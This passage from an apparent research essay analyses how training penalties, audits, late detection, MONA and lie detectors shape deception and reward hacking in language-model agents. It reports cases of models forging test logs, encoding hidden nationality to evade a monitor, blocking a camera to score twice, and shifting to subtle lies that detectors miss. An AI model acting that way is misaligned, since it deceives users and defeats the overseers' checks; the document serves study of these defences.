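Maximum penalties for every lie would also break Bentham's rule about choosing between two offences, because a developer could not penalize the worse one more heavily. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gave the example of a thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars and so might as well steal $5,000. He called the missing deterrent against the larger theft *marginal deterrence*.

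In the import example, a small lie might be the sentence "I tested this with a dropped connection", and a larger one would be to forge a test log to support it. Suppose checks catch the unsupported sentence 20% of the time, and the forged log cuts this to 10%. If either lie earns 1 when missed and −4 when caught, the sentence alone averages 0 and the forgery averages 0.5. Training would then favour forgery once the policy had tried both. To remove that advantage, a forged log would have to earn −9 when caught.

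A steep scale of penalties can conflict with deterring minor lies, because the penalties at the bottom may be too small. Polinsky and Shavell identify this conflict and describe a situation that eases it. When one search can reveal offences of every kind, the authorities have to search often enough to deter the worst of them, and at that rate the minor ones do not need the maximum penalty. An audit of a coding run is such a search, because an engineer who looks for a forged log will also see a skipped test or an unsupported sentence.

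Dividing by the standard deviation can erase the difference between large and small penalties. If a forged log is the only penalised attempt in one group, a false sentence is the only one in another, and the other attempts in each group score equally, both lies get −2.6. Because checks catch the forgery half as often, training would then suppress it less than the false sentence. The difference between their penalties survives only when both lies appear in the same group or the other scores vary.

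### A test with the average fine held constant

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether equal average penalties have equal effects in training. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to answer ordinary user requests. A second small model, the proxy, scored the answers. The proxy had learned from pairs of answers ranked by two larger reward models, and it agreed with them on about 80% of new pairs. The researchers used the average of the two larger models' scores, the gold score, as a stand-in for true quality.

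Wang and colleagues call the part of the proxy score that the gold score does not support *rent*, the economists' word for unearned income. Without audits, rent made up 41% of the model's gain in proxy score by the end of training. Some of this rent came from formatting, which is not deceptive, but the proxy also gave higher scores to confident specifics than to honest uncertainty. When asked about studies, laws and towns that did not exist, the unaudited models invented details 97% of the time, up from 83% before reinforcement learning.

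An audit replaced the proxy score with the gold score and then deducted a fine for excessive rent:

reward = gold − F × max(0, proxy − gold − τ).

The tolerance τ was the rent that a tenth of the starting model's answers exceeded. The multiplier F was 50 when 2% of answers were audited, 20 at 5% and 5 at 20%, so the audit rate times F was always 1. An audited answer 0.2 above the tolerance lost 10 points at the 2% audit rate and 1 point at the 20% rate. Wang and colleagues chose this average penalty because it closed 44% of the gap in rent between no audits and full audits in short pilot runs.

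Each run had 600 updates of 512 answers each. At the end, two judge models from an unrelated family compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 300 requests. The win rate in the table is the share of requests on which they preferred the trained model's answer.

| Audits | Share of answers audited | Fine multiplier F | Win rate | Rent as a share of the proxy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
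| None | 0% | None | 66.6% | 41% |
| Random, no fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| Random, severe fine | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| Random, medium fine | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| Random, mild fine | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
| Every answer, no fine | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −26% |

Across the three random audit rates with fines, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.5 points. The researchers decided before the experiment that a clearly positive slope would count as support for certainty over severity. The estimate was almost the same using each judge alone. But nearly all of the rise came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, and quadrupling the rate to 20% added only half a point.

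The rent figures give less support to the idea that certainty deters better than severity. Severe fines at 2% and medium fines at 5% both halved the share of rent. Rare severe audits therefore discouraged unearned reward, but the judges saw hardly any improvement in the answers, because training had penalised padding without replacing it with much else.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to unstable updates. Their leave-one-out method did not divide by the standard deviation, so fines kept their full size, and a few fined answers dominated the updates in which they appeared. The most negative advantage in training was −28.7 with a 2% audit rate, −7.5 with a 20% rate and −1.3 without audits.

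More audits also give the model more gold scores to learn from, which could improve its answers without any deterrence. At the 5% audit rate, runs with audits but no fines gained 1.4 points over runs without audits, while runs with fines gained 4.3, so Wang and colleagues conclude that fines caused most of the effect. They did not test audits without fines at 2% or 20%. If the benefit of gold scores grew in proportion to the audit rate, it would be about 0.6 points at 2% and 5.6 points at 20%. The actual gains with fines were 0.6 and 4.8 points. The benefit may well level off before 20%, but without those control runs, we can't tell how much of the increase in gains with audit rate comes from more certain punishment and how much from better feedback.

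### Random audits, targeted audits and the threshold

The targeted audits checked an answer whenever the proxy scored it well above a second proxy from a different model family. Wang and colleagues set the threshold to select 5% of the starting model's answers. As training changed the model, the two proxies disagreed more often, and the share of answers audited rose to 8.2%. Random audits check a fixed share of answers throughout training.

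The targeted runs had a win rate 2.3 points higher than the runs with random audits at 5%, but the interval of −1.0 to 5.3 points includes zero. The paper claims that the two are equally efficient because random audits at 5% raised the win rate by 0.28 points per thousand audits and targeted audits raised it by 0.26. This holds only at the 5% rate. Random audits at 20% raised the win rate by about 0.08 points per thousand, and those runs used 2.4 times as many audits as the targeted runs but had a lower win rate.

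Targeting made a much bigger difference in the experiments by Li and colleagues. This may be partly because their random audits had an average penalty below the break-even level, whereas Wang and colleagues had first found an average fine that worked.

A fixed rule for choosing whom to audit also leaves some cases safe from audit. Economists who study taxes look for *bunching*, which is unusually many people reporting incomes just below a threshold where the rules become stricter. Wang and colleagues applied the same test to the disagreement between the two proxies. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores outside a narrow window below the audit threshold, then counted how many more answers fell inside the window than the curve predicted.

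With targeted audits, the window contained 3.7% more answers than predicted, with an interval of 0.1% to 7.5%. With random audits, which have no threshold to avoid, the excess was 0.1%. The difference of 3.6 percentage points has an interval of −0.2 to 7.6, so chance could explain it. The share of audited answers went up, so the model did not escape audits on a large scale. Even if the bunching is real, the model may not have known about the threshold. Training could have favoured the lower scores simply because answers just below the threshold escaped the fine that answers just above it received.

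The language models and proxies in these experiments had between one and two billion parameters, and each answer was a single reply of at most 1,024 tokens. The tests for invented details did not cover the audited models, so the results concern answer quality and unearned reward, not how often the models lied. The gold score was correct by definition and arrived in time for the same update, but an engineer who audits a 240-step repair can miss the lost records, or find them only after many later updates have rewarded the same false report.

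## What happens when deception is discovered late

A late discovery can still take away the reward for a false report, provided the policy has not yet learned from that reward. Suppose the model falsely claims at step 40 that interrupted imports now resume without losing data. A test might expose the lie at step 240, while the model is still working, or an engineer might find it that evening, before the trainer has used the attempt to update the policy. The engineer might also find it a week later, after a hundred updates, or a customer might find it months after release. The same penalty has a different effect at each of these times.

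### Discovery while the model is still working

Discounting weakens a penalty that arrives later in the same episode. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty that comes 200 steps after the lie keeps 0.99^200 of its size, or about 13%.

Discounting favours deception only if the reward for the lie comes before the penalty. If a single score at the end includes both, discounting shrinks them equally. But suppose the trainer pays 1 point for each milestone the model reports, including a false one at step 40, and a test at step 240 exposes half of such lies. A loss of 2 points per exposed lie would cancel the gain on average without discounting, but discounting raises the required loss to about 15 points.

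Trainers can avoid the problem by not discounting, as in *T1*. This works even when they assign the reward only to the last token the model writes, a setup that *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes.

A penalty can fade even without discounting if the trainer uses a critic to predict the final score. Generalised advantage estimation, a widely used method, credits each step with the later changes in this prediction, multiplying each change by a factor λ for every step in between. If the critic predicts success until the test fails at step 240, the whole drop in its prediction comes at that step. At λ = 0.95, the steps just before the test receive most of the penalty, and only 0.95^200 of the drop, or about 0.0035%, reaches the claim at step 40.

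Setting λ to 1 removes this loss. So does a critic that learns to lower its prediction as soon as the false claim appears, because the penalty then falls on the claim itself. But such a critic has learned to recognise the lie, and a developer with a detector that good could have caught it at step 40.

### Discovery before the update

After the episode ends, the trainer can still correct the score without any loss until it computes the update. If an engineer discovers before then that the import report is false, the score changes from 1 to −S, and every advantage in the group is the same as if the check had been immediate.

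The length of the interval depends on the training system. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2026) describes how Alibaba trains agents to build whole software repositories from written specifications. The model makes 16 attempts at each task, and the trainer cannot compute an advantage until all 16 have valid scores. With a 122-billion-parameter model, an attempt took 1.93 hours on average, and the slowest of each 16 took 2.96 hours. If all 16 start together, the average attempt waits about an hour for the slowest, so checking it need not delay training if the check takes less than an hour. Attempts by the larger Qwen 3.8 took longer, and on 61% of its tasks the slowest ran for at least four hours.

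Many training episodes are shorter. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, reports that agent episodes run from 10 to more than 100 turns and often use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. *Long-MDR* (2026) trained research agents over 75 or more rounds of tool use, which it describes as substantially longer than in earlier work on such agents. Qwen 3.8 used about 700,000 tokens per attempt.

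Some systems leave almost no time to correct a score. In *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), the model makes one attempt per task, and the trainer can learn from each attempt as soon as it finishes, without waiting for others. A check that takes an hour may therefore come too late to change the score.

A developer could hold every attempt back from training until an audit is complete, but the policy would keep changing in the meantime. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) calls this ageing of finished attempts *waiting staleness*. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that an AI agent, reproducing an earlier result, found that training on attempts from a sufficiently old version of the policy made the policy collapse. The policy stayed stable when the trainer reweighted the old text by how likely the current policy was to write it.

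Qwen 3.8 received 48 updates in 75.4 hours, or one about every 1.6 hours. At that pace, an attempt is about 15 updates old by the time a day-long audit of it finishes. In experiments with the smaller model, Wang, Zhou and colleagues kept the average lag to 1 or 1.5 updates. A developer could instead pause training until the audits finish, but this would leave expensive processors idle.

Another option is to leave attempts with unfinished audits out of the training update. QwenGyre does this when its scoring software cannot produce a valid score within the time limit. The update then neither rewards nor discourages a lie in an excluded attempt.

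### Which text the penalty reaches

Even when the score is corrected promptly, the correction lowers the score of the whole attempt without identifying which part was the lie. Under GRPO, as Zhang points out, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. If the import attempt contains 100,000 tokens of the model's own text and the false claim takes up 20, then 99.98% of the text that the update discourages is other material, such as honest searching and testing. These errors partly cancel over many attempts, because the honest steps also appear in attempts with good scores. But training will probably need more attempts to single out a lie when more honest text surrounds it.

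Comparing individual steps locates a fault more precisely but adds noise. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole episode with credit for each step, weighting the two by how improbable the model's output was at that step. This gave higher success rates than the comparison methods in simulated household and shopping tasks.

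A developer can also measure the effect of a lie by restoring the program, the files and the model's context to their state at step 39, just before the lie. The model then continues once with the false claim and once with an admission, and the developer scores both with a check that catches the lie. Zhang shows that the average difference between such pairs is an unbiased measure of the effect if both continuations run under the same conditions. The developer may not be able to tell from the text of an attempt alone whether an action helped or harmed, because the text can leave out something that affected the result. The developer therefore has to save the full state before anyone suspects a lie, but the agent software in QwenGyre has no general way to save and resume a running attempt.

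Agents on long tasks also delegate work to sub-agents, which makes it harder to penalise the right text. QwenGyre trains on at most five records from each attempt, prioritises the main agent's records, and assigns the attempt's advantage to every record it selects. Suppose a sub-agent tells the main agent that the import test passed when it failed. If the trainer does not select the sub-agent's record, the penalty falls on the main agent's work instead of the text that contained the lie.

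### Discovery after the update

Once an update has rewarded the lie, later attempts are more likely to repeat it, and each repetition can earn another reward. Suppose 1% of attempts contain the lie, so the odds are 1 to 99, and each update multiplies the odds by e^0.05, or about 1.05. After 100 updates, the odds have grown by a factor of e^5, or 148, and 60% of attempts contain the lie. The table shows how long this would take at Qwen 3.8's pace.

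| Updates before discovery | Time at 1.6 hours per update | Attempts that contain the lie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 20 | 1.3 days | 2.7% |
| 50 | 3.3 days | 11% |
| 100 | 6.5 days | 60% |
| 150 | 9.8 days | 95% |

The growth of a lie in real training would be less regular. A rare lie may spread slowly at first because few attempts contain it, and a method that compares attempts within a group reinforces it less once most of the group scores equally well. The effect of a delay on the policy depends more on the number of updates than on the number of days. A week's delay can do great harm if training continues, but it does not spread the lie if training has stopped.

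If penalties always arrive late, each update penalizes fewer lies than it rewards while lying is spreading. Suppose each update uses 512 attempts, and every lie is discovered 100 updates after it earned its reward. At the hundredth update, about 307 attempts earn a reward for lying, while penalties arrive for only the five lies from the start. Each penalty would have to be about 60 times as large as each reward to offset the rewards. Lying therefore spreads in this example even though detection is certain. The number of lies penalized per update would catch up with the number rewarded only if the share of lies levelled off.

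### What a late penalty can undo

The developer can add the missing penalty to the old attempt and train on it again, but an earlier version of the model wrote that text. Many training algorithms compute the ratio of the text's probability under the current model to its probability under the earlier one, and limit the update once this ratio leaves a narrow band. Wang, Zhou and colleagues set the band at 0.995 to 1.005 for a whole attempt. In the usual version of the rule, a penalised attempt has no further effect on training once the ratio falls below the band. The penalty may therefore change nothing if the model now tells the same lie in different words.

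It is usually better to give the current policy the same task again and score its new attempts with a check that catches the lie, so that the penalties apply to what the model writes now. If each update lowers the log-odds of lying by 0.05, the share of lies takes another 100 updates to fall back from 60% to 1%. If the penalty lowers the log-odds three times as fast, it takes 33.

Restoring a copy of the weights from before the lie was first rewarded removes the reward's effect completely, but it also discards everything the model has learned since. Qwen 3.8 improved from 52.5% to 58.5% on a software benchmark over 48 updates, and restoring its starting weights would have lost that gain. Subtracting only the update that first rewarded the lie would not be enough, because that update influenced every later attempt.

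Correcting the model also does not repair damage elsewhere. A team that built on the faulty import routine still has to fix its own work, and anyone who trained another model on the false reports has to deal with that model separately.

### Discovery after deployment

A customer who finds lost records after release can complain, but nobody can still correct the attempt's score. The discovery affects training only if someone turns the incident into data or a test for a later model, much as OpenAI replayed its internal model's misbehaviour to test new safeguards.

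Few false reports may ever lead to a test. For example, if users discover 30% of them and tell the developer about 10% of those, and the developer turns half of the complaints into tests, 1.5% of false reports lead to a test. Still, one good test can influence thousands of training attempts, so complaints may be more useful than their small number suggests.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on reward hacking, calls such repairs *patching*. Patching assumes that, before serious harm occurs, overseers can recognise bad behaviour and developers can correct it without breaking the agent, switch off the old model and replace it. *MONA* considers these assumptions reasonable for current systems but expects some of them to fail as models become more capable. The first assumption is already doubtful when an agent gives a convincing false report, because the overseer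 may never learn that anything went wrong.

### Experiments on delayed feedback

No experiment appears to have varied the delay in detecting deception while keeping the chance of detection and the penalty constant. A study of speeding tickets near Prague came close to doing this with people. Machine learning researchers have delayed rewards or data, but in other settings.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) tested learning methods on artificial tasks whose reward came 10 to 50 steps late. The amount of training standard methods needed rose steeply with the delay, while the paper's own method hardly slowed down. That method trains a network to predict the final return from the whole sequence of actions, then moves the reward to the steps where the prediction changed. This could in principle move a late penalty back to the lie, but only if the network had learned to recognise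 the lie as the cause.

The delay in *Opportunistic View Materialization with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is more like a late audit. The study trained a system to decide which query results a database should store. The system could learn from each query only after a fixed number of later queries had passed. In a workload of 1,000 queries, delays under 200 did little harm, but a delay of 500 changed performance drastically because half of the data never arrived in time. During the delay, this system only had less to learn from, whereas a policy whose lie remains undiscovered receives the wrong reward. The database result therefore probably understates the harm of discovering deception late.

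Other work on delay is less directly relevant. *MDP Playground* (2019) varies reward delay in small test environments, while *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a dissertation, studies agents whose observations or actions arrive late. Researchers could test the effect of delay on deception directly by training several copies of one model with the same check and penalty, and correcting the scores after 0, 10 or 100 updates.

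### How far ahead the reward reaches

The period a reward covers limits which plans can earn it. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, sees this as a reason to doubt that training will produce a model with ambitious long-term goals. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he agreed that developers could easily accidentally train a deceptive model. But he expects them to run reinforcement learning over "a week or a month at most". By default, he would predict that such a model learns to take any opportunity for a high score within that time. He considers this very different from wanting to take over the world, which seems to require much longer-term goals.

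Shah accepts that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, and knows of no argument that rules this out, but he does not expect it to happen.

A more general version of this argument holds that training should favour a sneaky plan only to the extent that it pays off within T, the period of past action that a reward covers. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that people can imagine a plan that takes decades, judge its consequences as good or bad, and act on that judgement. He gave the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan. The plan covers more time than the child has been alive, so the period covered by past rewards cannot have set its length.

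Byrnes defended a strong claim about a future kind of AI that would plan with a model of the world, as he thinks the brain does, and made weaker claims about today's language models. The disagreement is about how reward changes a model. Reward may strengthen habits that raise scores, which need not extend beyond the period the reward covers, or it may give the model a goal that it may pursue for as long as it can plan. Scores alone are not enough to tell which has happened, as Mallen and Shlegeris argued about motives in general.

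Agents can already work on one task for longer than Alibaba's training episodes last. The agent in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* worked for ten days, but its software woke it at intervals and its work had to pass reviews, so this shows little about how far ahead the underlying model planned.

A limited window also protects some lies. It keeps reward from schemes that pay off after it closes, and in the same way it keeps punishment from lies that come to light after it closes. Suppose 90% of false reports eventually come to light, after 30 days on average, with a constant daily chance of discovery. If the trainer waits W days after a report before using its score, the detection probability that counts is

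0.9 × (1 − e^(−W/30)).

This gives a detection probability of 3% for a wait of one day, 19% for a week and 57% for 30 days. If the penalty is as large as the lost reward (S = 1) and admitting failure earns nothing, hiding a failure has the higher expected reward as long as the detection probability is below 50%. Of these three waits, only 30 days would remove the incentive. Even a week amounts to 107 updates at Qwen 3.8's pace. A longer wait also gives longer schemes time to earn reward, which weakens Shah's reason for optimism.

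If Byrnes is right that a model can plan further ahead than its training window, the prospect of discovery next month could deter it from deception, as it deters a person. A policy that has learned only to maximise this week's score would have no such reason to avoid deception.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

A developer can also make the window as short as possible. In *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (MONA), which Farquhar and colleagues, including Shah, proposed, each step earns its reward without regard to what happens later. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with its own reward and the rewards that follow. MONA credits it with

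r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the actual result. The model can still learn long plans, but only through steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

Suppose the model loosens a test at step 60, which helps a false report pass at step 240. Ordinary training rewards the edit because it contributed to a high final score. MONA rewards the edit only according to the overseer's approval at the time, regardless of the final score. So even if nobody can detect the hack, MONA removes the incentive for *multi-step reward hacking*, in which the high return requires at least two steps.

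Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, a coding task, a language model wrote tests and then a program that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how thorough they were. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training but wrote better programs. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to be a "bad programmer" so that training had room to improve it.

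The second setting involved deception more directly. A model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model rarely triggered the monitor but conveyed nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's decisions became much less accurate, so it was using the hidden information. The MONA-trained model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

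The third setting was a grid game in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Heath (2026) confirmed from the published data in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that an ordinarily trained agent hacked the reward this way 91.5% of the time, and a MONA-trained agent never did. Farquhar and colleagues also tried intermediate versions of MONA that optimise over several steps. Longer horizons made hacking more likely, but when the overseer's estimates were poor, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

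These results depend on keeping actual outcomes out of the approval. In a variant of the loan task, a frozen model finished the task from each summary, and the summary's approval depended on how good the resulting decision was. Hidden information about nationality then reappeared in the summaries. A late audit would create the same problem if a developer used its result to approve or penalise the steps that led to a false report, because training would again favour early steps that help a later lie survive the audit.

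MONA also does not discourage lies that are rewarded immediately. If the model falsely says "I tested this with a dropped connection" and the overseer believes it, the model receives approval in the same step. The paper therefore recommends steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately.

MONA's main drawback is reduced capability, because an overseer may not approve a good step whose value is hard to foresee. The paper's example is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder at first but turned out to be brilliant. In theory, MONA finds the best policy if the overseer judges future value perfectly. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from that point on, MONA does at least as well as copying the expert. Ordinary training can usually earn a higher score than either, which is a real gain where the score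 measures what the developer wants. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve monitoring before resorting to MONA for current systems. Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because it reduces capability.

It is uncertain how much capability an agent would lose under a realistic overseer. Heath replaced the perfect approval in the grid game with approval from a model trained on examples. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, while the original experiments used about a million, so much of the gap may come from the short training.

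## Whether penalties teach honesty or concealment

Penalties for caught lies can make a model honest, or they can leave it telling only the lies that nobody catches. The break-even formula cannot predict which will happen, because the detection probability p changes as the policy learns to tell different lies.

### Why the catch rate falls

Suppose half of the reports on the import bug are honest. Another 35% contain an obvious lie, which the monitor always catches, and 15% contain a subtle lie, which it always misses. The monitor therefore catches 70% of lies. If an honest report earns a reward of 1, an undetected lie 2 and a caught lie −1, the average lie earns −0.1, far less than an honest report. Suppose also that each update multiplies the probability of each kind of report by e^(0.1R), where R is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

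| Updates | Honest reports | Obvious lies | Subtle lies | Share of lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 35% | 15% | 70% |
| 5 | 57% | 15% | 28% | 34% |
| 10 | 52% | 5% | 43% | 10% |
| 20 | 31% | 0.4% | 69% | 0.6% |
| 30 | 14% | Under 0.1% | 86% | Under 0.1% |

Reports become more honest at first because obvious lies disappear faster than subtle ones spread. A developer who looked only at the first few updates would think the penalty had worked. After 30 updates, 86% of reports are false, and the unchanged monitor catches almost none of them. This can happen without the policy having any information about what the monitor looks for, just as a policy can bunch below an audit threshold without any information about the threshold.

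Experiments have produced the same pattern, although real monitors do not divide lies so cleanly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, penalised agents whenever a fixed monitor flagged deception. In a role-playing task and a search task, deception first declined and then rose sharply. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested a monitor that probed a model's activations as the model wrote short biographies and could gain reward by inventing facts. The probe caught 68% of the bad cases in the data used to build it, but only about 30% of those that emerged in training. It had learned from other tasks, so some of the drop may reflect differences between the two sets of data.

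### A lie detector that decides which answers to reward

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a model with lie detectors of different accuracy and measured how often it lied after training. Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened with its app's recommendations. According to the background facts, the app recommended age-inappropriate content to underage users, but the deceptive answer is that there were no unusual incidents. An answer counts as deceptive only if it contradicts the background facts.

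The detector is also a probe. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples, assuming that a developer could afford reliable labels for that many. For the rest, they simulated a cheap labeller who prefers lies and an expensive one who reviews whatever the detector flags. An undetected lie gets a reward of 2, the truth 1 and a caught lie −1. The chance that the labellers choose the lie over the truth is

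e^L / (e^L + e^T),

where L and T are the rewards for the lie and the truth. They therefore choose an undetected lie 73% of the time and a caught lie 12% of the time. (The paper prints 5% for the caught lie, but the formula gives 12%, as a follow-up study also states.) A reward model learned from these choices to score new answers, and Cundy and Gleave then used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, to earn high scores.

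With a fixed catch rate p, a lie earns 2(1 − p) − p, or 2 − 3p, on average. The truth earns 1, so a detector that catches more than a third of lies should favour honesty. But against a detector that caught 57% of the lies in the dataset, the trained policy lied in 93% of its answers, even though the average lie should have earned only 0.29. With a detector that caught 95%, the policy lied in 8%. The shift to honesty was abrupt and came at a catch rate of about 70–75%, more than twice the break-even value.

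The calculation goes wrong because the 57% applies only to the lies in the dataset, which other models wrote. The policy learned to tell different lies, and almost all of them scored below the detector's threshold. A lie that always passes earns 2, twice as much as the truth. One third may still be the right threshold for the catch rate on the policy's own lies, but a developer cannot measure that rate before training.

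Honesty at the 95% catch rate needs another explanation, since an undetected lie would still have earned a reward of 2. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model saw too few undetected lies to learn that labellers preferred them. When they gave a reward model access to the true rewards, the policies generally lied more at the same catch rate. A more accurate reward model is normally an improvement, but here it reproduced the labellers' preference for undetected lies more closely.

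Many of the deceptive policy's lies still scored higher on the detector than truthful answers did, so a stricter threshold could have caught them, but it would also have caused more false alarms.

### Exploration and the starting model

Under GRPO, the policy learns from its own answers, so it can discover lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair and lowers that of the other. DPO uses only the answers already in the dataset, so the policy never tests a lie of its own. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, a DPO policy lied in 15% of its answers, whereas the simulated labellers would have chosen the lie in about 23% of pairs. Deception under DPO rose gradually as detectors got worse and stayed below 25% at the catch rates Cundy and Gleave consider realistic.

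Without exploration, an agent that repairs software could not find repairs that nobody has shown it, but exploring can also lead it to a false report that passes.

A milder restraint is to deduct reward when the policy drifts from a *reference model*, usually the model that reinforcement learning started from. The deduction is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In theory, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(R/β), where R is the answer's reward, and then rescales. If an undetected lie earns one point more than the truth, its probability relative to the truth rises by a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Training usually stops well short of this optimum, but the calculation shows why a small β restrains only lies that the reference model would almost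 never tell.

The experimental results changed in the direction the formula predicts. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, training with β below 0.05 produced policies that gave undetected lies in about 90% of their answers. Larger values reduced deception towards zero. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, β mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models would accept a large β, because training for reasoning has used smaller and smaller values.

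This restraint also depends on the honesty of the reference model. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, adjusting β so that every policy drifted about equally far from its reference model. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. Larger reward models were better at favouring undetected lies when the detector was weak, but larger reference models lied less to begin with. In 12 of 14 sets of runs, the analysis could not tell which of these two influences on the final policy was larger.

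When set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained on a different dataset from the one it was tested on flagged more than 30% of truthful answers from Qwen models. Reviewing every flagged answer would then take a lot of work, but Hollinsworth and colleagues found that rejecting them all without review made policies about as honest.

Both studies used single replies that were clearly false given the background facts. Their thresholds should not be applied to a 240-step repair, where the evidence against a false report may be one line of tool output.

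### Accuracy before training is a poor guide

The lie detector affected the policy only through the labels. Wong and colleagues instead applied penalties directly during reinforcement learning, to a 4-billion-parameter model solving programming problems. A loophole let the model pass the tests without a working solution, and it ended up exploiting this in all ten unmonitored runs. It still did so in most runs with penalties from a probe or a language-model judge.

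For comparison, Wong and colleagues created artificial monitors by taking the correct verdicts and reversing 10% or 30% of them at random. These discouraged hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Random errors have no pattern that training can exploit, so p stays constant and average reward becomes a useful guide again. A hack earned 3.5 points and lost 3 if the monitor caught it, so against the monitor that was right 90% of the time it averaged 3.5 − 0.9 × 3, or 0.8. Honest attempts, which solved the problem about 35% of the time, averaged about 1.25 after false alarms.

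Real monitors' errors had patterns. Four language-model judges were similarly accurate before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training. The model trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge genuinely solved 19.4% of test problems after training, compared with 12.7% for the model trained with Qwen3 235B as the judge.

A policy trained against one judge also became harder for other judges to catch. In three runs where the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30–34%. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check for concealment, but this result makes that safeguard less dependable. Wong and colleagues note that stronger judges or better instructions might have kept accuracy from falling.

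Low rates of misbehaviour can also hide a detector's declining reliability. One probe, built from earlier runs in the same environment, suppressed hacking in new runs, but the policy's activations shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores, making it less reliable.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how long such a failure can take to appear. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems, with instructions that permitted shortcuts. Under neutral instructions, the model took a shortcut in fewer than 1% of attempts. With no penalty, it cheated in 82–91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. The researchers then compared penalties based on two detectors. One classified the words in the finished files, and the other, HackTrace, used the activations the model had produced while writing them.

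| Training updates | Passing attempts that cheated, text detector | Passing attempts that cheated, HackTrace |
|---|---|---|
| 21–120 | 5.6% | 2.2% |
| 121–240 | 46% | 1.5% |

Over the first 120 updates, both penalties seemed to work, and HackTrace looked only somewhat better. By update 240, the chance that the text detector scored a cheating solution above an honest one had fallen from 96% to 14%, which is worse than chance. HackTrace, which was not used in the text detector's training runs, flagged 96% of the later shortcuts in them. Most of these shortcuts came from a few runs, so it is uncertain how much shortcut-taking rebounded. Another detector, based on features of the finished files, stayed accurate for all 240 updates, so reading text is not in itself the weakness.

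Jiang and colleagues found that detectors trained only on successful exploits often rated failed attempts at cheating as less suspicious than honest work. A penalty based on such a detector would do little to discourage the attempts.

A model that conceals the truth can still represent it internally. One of the models in Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles learned to bluff during training, but a probe built before that training could still read the correct answer from its activations. Training can also reverse some concealment. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) started with a model that had learned to hide failures from a monitor reading its written reasoning. They then trained it further, rewarding reasoning that was informative about its output, without using the monitor. The monitor's catch rate on the remaining hacks rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, and its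 false positive rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%.

### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

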